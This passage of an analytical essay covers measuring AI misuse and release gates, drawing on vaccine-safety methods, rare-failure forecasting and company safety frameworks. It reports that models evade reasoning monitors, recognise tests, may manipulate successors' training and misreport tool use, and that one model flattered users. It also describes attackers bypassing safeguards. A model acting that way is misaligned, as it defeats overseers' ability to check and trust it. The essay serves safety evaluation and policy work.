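| Date of exposure | Time of each request | The harm may come months later |
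| Diagnosis | Investigator's judgment that AI was involved | Usually no test can confirm it |
| Hospital records | Reports to police, banks and security firms | Many victims report nothing |
| Baseline rate | Earlier figures for fraud or hacking | These change for many other reasons |
| Unexposed comparison group | Attacks made without the model | Attackers can use a rival model |

Even good records of AI misuse would be hard to connect. In Mexico, the infant who received the vaccine was also the one who might develop intussusception, so researchers could match a hospital record with a vaccination card. When a thief uses AI to steal from someone, the developer has a record of the thief's requests and the victim's bank has a record of the loss, but nothing in either record links it to the other. A self-controlled case series needs the dates of exposure and harm for the same person, so it cannot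 be used in such cases.

Victims often cannot help reveal misuse, because they don't know that AI was involved. In one case Anthropic describes, a group it links to Russian espionage broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels. The group redirected guests' connections to its own servers, where it had prepared fake messages to trick the guests into installing malicious software. It used AI to automate much of its work. A guest might eventually notice something wrong with an infected phone, but malicious software works the same way whether a person or a model wrote it.

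Professional investigators may also have to infer whether attackers used AI. When Google announced the first zero-day exploit (a tool that attacks a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it had linked to AI, it said only that it believed the attackers had used AI to develop it.

Investigators can also blame AI for too much. Russian operatives used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre aimed at Latin America, but much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Counting all of the centre's publications as AI propaganda would have overstated the model's role. Some attacks that did involve AI would also have happened without it, just as some vaccinated infants would have had intussusception without the vaccine.

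A comparison group could help show how much harm a release causes, but rival models make one hard to find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly caught people using several models. One operation, probably from Russia, had ChatGPT write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video generators. Suppose a developer released a model in half the world's countries and compared thefts there with thefts in the other half. Thieves with access to the model could rob people in countries without it, where local thieves could also use a competitor's model. In the malaria vaccine pilots, only some children got the vaccine early, but with AI, nearly everyone who was supposed to wait would already have a similar product.

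Rivals can also make a developer's own figures look too good. If better safeguards drive criminals to another company's model, the developer will record less misuse even though the number of victims stays the same.

### Tools for counting misuse

Several tools now count some part of AI misuse:

| Tool | What it counts | What it misses | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Activity on a developer's own service | Open-weight models, rivals and the effects on victims | One OpenAI analysis covered 1.3 million conversations |
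| Developers' misuse reports | Cases that investigators detected and chose to publish | Undetected and unremarkable cases | One Anthropic analysis covered 832 banned accounts |
| Incident databases | Mostly harms that reached the news | Harms nobody reported or connected with AI | 233 incidents in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Most fraud and theft | No public summary due before 2027 |
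| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Incidents the developer never learns of | No duty to publish a total |

Usage logs are the best of these records, since they contain the exact words of each request. But a large service receives far more requests than people could read, and most are private, so developers use software to look for patterns. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations, groups similar ones and shows analysts the groups instead of the conversations. To protect privacy, it leaves out groups with too few users. That is sensible for studying how people use AI at work, but it can hide the lone misuser a safety team most wants to find.

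The choice of conversations matters too. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 after removing details that identified users. They excluded business accounts, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and use through the API. This sample suited their study of how often the model itself misbehaved, but it would be a poor one for finding hackers, because 80% of the accounts in Anthropic's study of banned accounts had misused the company's own coding tool, Claude Code.

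*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored how dangerous each was. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

This does not mean misuse became 1.7 times as common. The accounts were a subset of those Anthropic had banned, chosen because investigators knew enough about them to classify their methods. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain part of the rise, just as publicity raised the number of reports about RotaShield. Estimating the risk per user would also require knowing how many people used Claude and how many misusers Anthropic failed to catch.

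Anthropic might be able to estimate the second number, because it finds cases in more than one way. Its page *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, an enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. Epidemiologists estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two such searches:

total cases ≈ cases found by first search × cases found by second search ÷ cases found by both

If Anthropic's software found 100 misusers, outside tips identified 40, and 20 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 200 (100 × 40 ÷ 20), of whom the two searches together would have found 120. The formula assumes the searches are independent, but careful criminals probably evade both. The true total would therefore be higher, though even a low estimate would be more useful than none.

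Anthropic's September report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and presents what the company calls its most notable cases, not typical ones. The company found misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models in only one of these cases, in which someone trained another model on their answers. This is weak evidence about the Mythos models, because only vetted organisations were supposed to have them. It is stronger evidence about Fable 5, which had been on general sale for about two months by the end of August. Fable 5's safeguards may have worked, but criminals may also have found Anthropic's less protected models good enough. One group used those models to help steal data from companies, and reached an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

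OpenAI also publishes case studies. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts in June 2026, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described one campaign in August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two in October. The August campaign seems to have reached few people. These reports can help people recognise such campaigns, but five examples cannot show whether propaganda made with AI is becoming more common.

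Google has a wider view of misuse because it also has evidence from victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) combines data from Google's Gemini model with evidence from Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that companies hire after being hacked. The group's November update covers misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini. But small charities and individual victims, such as pensioners, are unlikely to hire Mandiant, so its evidence probably underrepresents them.

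Incident databases depend mostly on journalists. The non-profit AI Incident Database collects reports that people submit, most of them news stories, and the OECD's monitor searches the news automatically. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The increase could reflect more harm or more interest in AI. The total is far below the number of accounts in Guru and colleagues' study, which covered one kind of misuse at one company in one year.

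Reporting laws could fill some of these gaps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Misuse must be reported only if the harm comes from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The theft of an airline's passenger records would probably not qualify.

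The EU AI Act has a lower threshold for reporting. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report incidents that lead to, among other things, a death, serious harm to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. But both laws place the duty on the developer, who may never hear about the victim. A hospital that turns patients away after an attack has no reason to call an AI company if it does not suspect that AI was involved.

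### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Even if a trial is too small to include a rare failure, researchers may be able to predict it from near misses. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request it refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that chance for each request in a test set, then use the highest values to predict how likely the worst request in a much larger set is to get a harmful answer.

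They found a regular pattern. If the chance of a harmful answer is written as 10⁻ˣ, then x shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Number of requests | Chance of harm from the riskiest request | x |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 | 2.67 |
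| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 | 1.78 |

Between the first two rows, x falls by a third. If it keeps falling by a third, the riskiest of 100,000 requests will get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries, even though the test of 1,000 requests probably produced no harmful answers. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest results on a suitable scale instead of using two points.

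The method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without a forecast the developer would know only that nothing had gone wrong yet.

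The method assumes that later requests will be of the same kind as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach in response to the model, and their forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in scale. They suggest that developers could run a small trial to collect realistic requests. That works for predicting ordinary failures, but vetted users would supply the wrong requests for predicting misuse.

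Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how much this assumption matters. They applied the same method to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, to predict the highest chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. Such errors can occur when a kind of request is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear after release. If a model's answers to ordinary requests reveal little about its answers to the rare kind, no forecast based on ordinary requests can succeed. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrained the models to make their failures easier to predict, which cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. The experiments used a game about keeping a password secret and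 a simple simulated world with traps, so it is too early to rely on the technique for real misuse.

Angell and colleagues estimate small probabilities in another way. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect its answers, and correct for the alteration. If the altered copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular answer, they give that answer a thousandth of the weight. With 500 answers, they could estimate a chance of about one in 10,000. But they also found that innocent changes of wording could shift the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten, so an estimate for one version of a request is a poor guide to the chance for another.

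In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how rarely random prompts produce extreme behaviour, without access to the model's internals. They generate prompts at random, keep those that produce the most extreme behaviour, search for more like them and repeat. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, the prompts that survive four rounds are of a kind that makes up about one in 10,000 random prompts (0.1⁴). They needed as few as 200 tests per estimate, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they studied excessively long and repetitive answers, and they warn that their figures do not estimate how often people will encounter the behaviour in real use.

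In the test closest to real use, Williams and colleagues had a new model write the next reply in old ChatGPT conversations and counted how often it misbehaved. Their predictions from these counts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Overall, though, the method did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

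GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live service, which engineers can correct. The limits of sample size are harder to overcome. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

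When deciding whether to release a model, underestimating the risk of misuse is usually worse than overestimating it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring forecasts that can penalise underestimates more heavily. This would discourage researchers from preferring a forecasting method that is accurate on average but misses the dangerous cases.

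### People who would appear last in the data

Some people who receive a product early can take the longest to appear in its safety data, like the infants in Mexico's first phase who lived far from a hospital. The victims of AI misuse who are easiest to miss are those who have no dealings with the developer, such as elderly people too embarrassed to report a fraud, small organisations with no security staff, and speakers of languages the developer's investigators do not read.

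Harm to whole countries may also be hard to detect. The espionage group that attacked hotel guests also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic could investigate because the group was using Claude. If the group had used a downloaded model, no developer would have had a record of the attack, and the people whose records it stole might never have learned of the theft.

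Active surveillance would instead start with the victims. Before a release, researchers could choose banks, hospitals and software maintainers in several countries, including poor ones, and pay them to record every case of a few agreed kinds. Banks could count frauds in which someone impersonated a relative or an official. Hospitals could count attacks that disrupted treatment, and maintainers could count flaws that attackers exploited before a fix was ready. The sites should record all these cases, whether or not staff suspect AI was involved, because otherwise the counts would mostly reflect what staff suspect.

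The network would need to be large. Suppose the banks normally see 2,000 such frauds a month. Chance alone would move that figure by about 45 (the square root of 2,000), so a rise of 10%, or 200 cases, would stand out. If the banks saw only 50 a month, a rise of 10% would be 5 cases, less than the usual random variation of about 7. Fraud also varies with the seasons and as criminals switch between schemes, so the network would need at least a year of figures from before the release.

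Such a count could show that harm was rising but not which model was responsible. To identify the model, the sites could send attack code and fraudulent messages to the major developers, who would search their logs for matches. A match would link the victim to a particular model. Developers would need strict rules on who could request a search, since a government could use the same system to find the author of a leaflet. A search with no matches would not rule out AI, because the attacker might have used a downloaded model.

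Even a good monitoring network would reveal little about misuse during a stage of two or three weeks with 20 customers. It would be more useful during a wide release, when a developer can still tighten safeguards or withdraw access to a hosted model.

### Faults that appear early

A small group of users is enough to reveal a common fault. If Fable 5 handed requests to a weaker model in 4% of sessions, a thousand users with ten sessions each would encounter this 400 times, and those who had asked something harmless would have good reason to complain. But the early users need to resemble the later ones. Security specialists will notice when a model refuses to examine a suspicious file, but not that it also refuses to help a novelist with a murder scene.

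Finding weaknesses in safeguards depends more on users' skill than on their number. Within days of Fable 5's launch, Amazon's researchers found the bypass that led to its suspension, while most customers would never have looked for one. When the model returned, Anthropic set up a programme to collect suspected bypasses through HackerOne, a site where security researchers submit flaws. In a limited release, a hundred skilled testers can do the same work. Their results show what a determined misuser could achieve, but not how many people would attempt misuse.

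A limited release can also reveal harm to the users themselves if someone measures it, which OpenAI failed to do before releasing the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. If a model seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a trial with 10,000 users should produce about ten cases. The methods of vaccine research are useful again here because the person exposed is also the person harmed. With a patient's consent, a hospital could compare the date of a mental health crisis with the dates on which the patient used a chatbot. Researchers would have to be careful about cause and effect, since a person may turn to a chatbot because a crisis has already begun. Studies of the rotavirus vaccine don't have this problem, because an oncoming bowel blockage doesn't lead parents to have an infant vaccinated.

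## Can evaluation gates fixed in advance work for AI?

Evaluation gates fixed in advance can work for AI harms that testers can provoke before a release, provided someone other than the developer applies them. The leading companies' frameworks describe dangerous abilities beforehand, but company executives decide when the protections are good enough, and some requirements depend on what rivals do.

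### What the company frameworks require

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and the September 2025 revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Part of the gate | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Tests and other evidence, weighed in a published risk report | Tests of hacking, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement | Early-warning tests |
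| Threshold | Described in words, such as AI doubling the pace of AI progress | "High" and "Critical" levels | "Critical capability levels" |
| Required action | Planned protections and reports; delay only in certain competitive situations | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | A written safety argument before general release or large-scale internal use |
| Decider | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, advised by an internal safety group | A corporate governance body |
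| Effect of rivals | Duty to delay depends on the company's lead or on rivals' protections | May relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt them |

Most of these thresholds are described in words, without a number. Anthropic's threshold for ordinary chemical and biological weapons, for example, is a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use them. Anthropic's first policy specified some tests in advance, but the company dropped that approach in October 2024. It argued that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In its present policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is low.

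An argument can take account of evidence that nobody anticipated when setting fixed tests, but the people who run the company also decide whether its argument is strong. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic has replaced firm barriers with arguments that it considers reasonable itself. OpenAI has much the same problem. The Decoder reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations and that management decides. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* finds it very unclear how much assurance the misuse safeguards must provide.

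Anthropic's thresholds also leave out hacking. They cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage their developers, and the automation of research. Yet the company restricted Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, so the year's best-known limited release fell outside the policy's thresholds. Mowshowitz accepts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to meet the company's definition, but still finds the omission odd.

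In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI attached three conditions to its clause about rivals. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards quietly, but a careless competitor can still lower the standard that OpenAI must meet, as the press report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) pointed out.

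### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a much firmer commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If its models advanced faster than its protections, Anthropic would have to stop until the protections caught up. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

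Version 3.0 removed that requirement. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own. It must still delay a model in two situations. The first is when it has developed a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections are worse than theirs.

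Anthropic is most likely to face a situation between these two, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak protections. The policy then requires no delay, although the company may still pause and says it would strongly consider doing so. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report.

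Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others continue, it argues, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

The argument is plausible, but Anthropic changed the rule before it needed to, since it wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Every developer can also use the same argument. If each company continues because the others would, none stops, even if all would prefer a joint pause. The drug industry avoids this problem through regulation. Merck could accept stopping rules for its RotaTeq trial knowing that GSK also had to satisfy regulators about intussusception, so caution did not simply mean losing the market to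 a rival.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked for a joint solution. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in a September essay he urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus for the company's planned stock market listing to mean that it does not intend to slow down alone.

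### Safeguards switched on as a precaution

The frameworks have changed what companies do. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections, which include better security for the model's weights and classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic used them because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. When OpenAI announced the Astra precautions, it recalled making similar preparations in June 2025, as its models were approaching the High level for biology.

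This was a good use of a threshold. If a company waits for proof of danger, a disaster may happen first, while unnecessary classifiers only use some computing power and annoy some users. The precaution was also fairly easy because it did not require Anthropic to withhold the model.

The rest of the record is more mixed. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the main danger came from large numbers of people bypassing the safeguards, and that theft by an insider would do little to increase it. Even if that reasoning is right, a company that can revise a standard just before applying it has less reason to do expensive work to meet it.

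Some early lapses were minor. Anthropic (2026) reports that in its first year, one round of tests finished three days late and others lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It responded to the delay partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a more serious failure, a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company raised its rating of the chemical and biological risk, though not above "low". A test on launch day cannot detect a safeguard that stops working later, so the checks need to be repeated after a model passes the gate.

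### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic faced a harder case in November 2026, when it said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. A company meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably include automation.

"Dramatically" means at least double the normal rate, or two years' usual progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, a ninefold gain, so double speed would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. The company must compare the pace with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much to research, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

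The company had revised this definition in April and again in July. The July version excludes cases where AI speeds up research but something else slows it down by as much. That clarification may be sensible, but outsiders would have had more reason to trust the definition if the company had settled it before its models came close to meeting it.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its general pace of progress and its expectations of future models, not on observations of its current ones. The day before, it had concluded in a system card (a safety report published with a model) that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the system card concerned a single model and the statement to investors concerned the direction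 of the company's research.

Using expectations has an advantage because tests of finished models show how fast research was going months earlier. Anthropic admitted in an earlier filing that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen, and the company did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

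### METR's figures beside Anthropic's

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, provides the best outside check on that judgment. It had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Part of the evidence came from a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone, but later tests supported the conclusion.

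In the August report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the company considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

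METR then examined Anthropic's progress up to October in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using internal data that few outsiders had seen. Its central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on clearly defined tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists some of the figures behind this estimate. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Varying the method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

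The interval around this estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the estimate cannot settle whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of two. Anthropic would have crossed it under a rule that assumes a crossing unless the company can show that the factor is below two, but not under a rule that requires proof that the factor is above two. Anthropic's policy does not specify which rule applies. The designers of the RotaTeq trial avoided this problem by applying their pass mark to the upper end of the confidence interval.

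The threshold may also trigger too late. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, believes Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates what a doubling implies about the researchers themselves. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so if computing power grows at its usual rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

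research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling output requires four times the labour, and tripling it nine times. AI would therefore have to make researchers four to nine times as productive before the overall pace doubled. The model is very simple, but it suggests a company could get an earlier warning by measuring how much AI speeds up its staff. Anthropic's policy mentions that earlier or easier thresholds might be sensible.

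Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything, and the company decided for itself how to respond. Its policy calls for ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and requires an outsider to review its risk reports. A delay was compulsory only if no competitor was close, which Anthropic could hardly have shown when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month.

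Outside review has limits too. METR could report its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the company had the right to veto publication of an earlier review, though it made no redactions. METR could only publish an opinion, whereas the safety board in the RotaTeq trial could recommend stopping the trial under rules that others had written.

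### Why a model can pass and still be dangerous

A test stops being useful when models score close to the maximum. Astra's 100% on one hacking test showed that it was highly capable, but not how much more capable than the test required. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research have also reached this point, as ai.rud.is notes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that these abilities were growing and becoming harder to measure. When tests stop being useful, developers rely more on surveys and judgment, like those METR criticised in the February report.

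A low score can also mislead, because people may later get more from the same model by giving it better tools, breaking a task into steps or letting it try many times. Kimi K3's success rate on the simulated network attack was one in ten. At that rate, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Whoever sets a pass mark therefore has to specify how many attempts the testers make, which tools they use and how much they spend.

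Developers can also set the pass mark well below the level they consider dangerous. Anthropic's first policy aimed for such a margin, equal to a sixfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because it could not predict how large the margin needed to be. That uncertainty seems to favor a generous margin over none.

The most troubling weakness is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of this than the previous model showed, and in some tests Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Vaccine trials do not have this difficulty, because counting cases of intussusception does not change whether an infant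 develops it.

Developers can reduce the problem by replaying real conversations, monitoring models during ordinary work, or examining their internal workings for signs that they recognise a test. But testers could still miss the worst behaviour of a model that recognises an artificial test only one time in ten, if that behaviour depends on an opportunity too unusual for them to reproduce.

Despite these weaknesses, developers can keep fixed gates if they set the question, the required confidence and the decision-maker in advance but allow the test itself to change. For example, an outside body could replace a saturated test with a harder one, as long as it did so before seeing how the new model performed. This would answer Anthropic's objection that good tests change quickly, and it would still prevent a developer from choosing its pass mark after seeing its score.

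### Use inside the company

A gate on public release comes too late to prevent harms that begin inside the developer's offices, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face. AI research also accelerates mainly inside the companies, which can use a new model for months before selling it.

Internal use can affect the gates themselves. Anthropic warns that AI systems used widely within an AI company might manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence the company uses to judge safety. If a model writes the tests for the next model and analyses the results, a fault in the older model could hide one in the newer model.

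The frameworks now cover some internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, and Google DeepMind requires a safety argument before large-scale internal deployment of models with advanced research abilities. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal deployment. But under its policy, the company has up to 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, so staff may have been using the model for weeks before the analysis is published.

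Internal gates need different measures from public ones. The company has few staff and already knows them, so blocking malicious customers matters less. It matters more whether the model tries to get around restrictions, whether one employee could misuse it unnoticed, and who can switch it off. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry even include protections against a company's own chief executive.

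### Borrowing from medicine

Several people have proposed licensing AI the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses drugs. A drug company needs the FDA's permission to begin testing a new drug on people, and again to sell it. It cannot sell the drug unless it shows that the drug is safe and effective enough. An equivalent for AI would require the developer of a very capable model to satisfy a public agency before releasing it.

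*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes four difficulties with applying FDA-style approval to AI: defining the product, harms too uncertain to estimate, risks that spread, and the number of different parties that develop and use a model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released in 2026, show why the product is hard to define. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, and a customer can connect either to new tools that the approving agency never tested. The paper suggests that better tests and experience with other AI rules could help overcome some of these difficulties.

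A licence would also give officials considerable power. They could favour certain companies, or delay a useful model because they fear blame for approving it. Large developers can afford long applications more easily than small ones. Published criteria, firm deadlines and a right of appeal would reduce these dangers, and the agency could exempt models below a certain level of ability. Officials can be involved in release decisions even without a licensing law, as the informal American system of 2026 has shown.

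Another idea from medicine is to test in phases. A 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine* (You et al.) proposes four phases for AI tools in hospitals. The hospital first checks whether the tool is safe without letting it influence care, then tests whether it works under controlled conditions. Next, the hospital compares the tool with existing practice in wider use, and then keeps monitoring it.

Phased testing modelled on clinical trials suits a hospital tool that reads scans or drafts notes, because the hospital knows what the tool is for and which patients it affects. Developers of general models can borrow the first phase by running a new model on old conversations, so that no user sees its answers. The later phases transfer less well to testing for misuse, because a developer cannot recruit typical criminals to attack real victims the way a trial recruits typical patients. Developers have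 to use hired testers instead.

### Limits on capability itself

In late 2026 the leading developers began to discuss a broader gate that would limit how capable models may become. The Next Web reported on 30 November that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would apply before any release, and because they would bind all participants, a cautious company would not fall behind by obeying them.

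Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text. For each word (or part of a word), the model assigns a probability to the one that actually comes next. For a passage of n words, the formula is:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gives the correct word a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second, its perplexity is √(2 × 8), or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

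The measure is appealing as a gate because developers can calculate it with little compute during training. It also keeps falling as models improve, so models do not quickly reach a perfect score as they can on a test with a fixed number of questions.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous. A developer might even make its model worse at predicting the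 particular text the agreement used.

These objections do not depend on Kaplan's working for a competitor of OpenAI, and they count against using perplexity alone. A limit would be harder to avoid if it applied when a model reached either a certain perplexity or a certain score on tests of dangerous abilities. Developers would still need to agree on who measures, what counts as an adequate safeguard, and who may move the limits as they "evolve". Without agreement on the last point, companies could relax each limit just as their models reached it.

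### An example of a gate

This example, with invented numbers, shows how a complete gate could work for a hosted model with strong hacking skills. Before the developer finishes training, a public agency publishes the measures and pass marks below. The agency's own staff write the test questions, keep them secret and run the tests.

| Stage | Who has access | Minimum length | Pass marks for the next stage |
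|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | 200 staff, on isolated computers with full logs | 2 weeks | No attempt to attack surrounding systems in 3,000 realistic tasks |
| Trusted access | 50 organisations that defend software; 100 hired testers attack the public safeguards | 4 weeks | At most 4 of 1,000 new disguised hacking requests succeed; no universal jailbreak |
| Limited public access | 1% of customers, with all safeguards on | 2 weeks | Safeguards block at most 2% of harmless security requests; developer fixes every serious bypass within 3 days |
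| General access | All customers | No end date | The agency repeats the tests every month |

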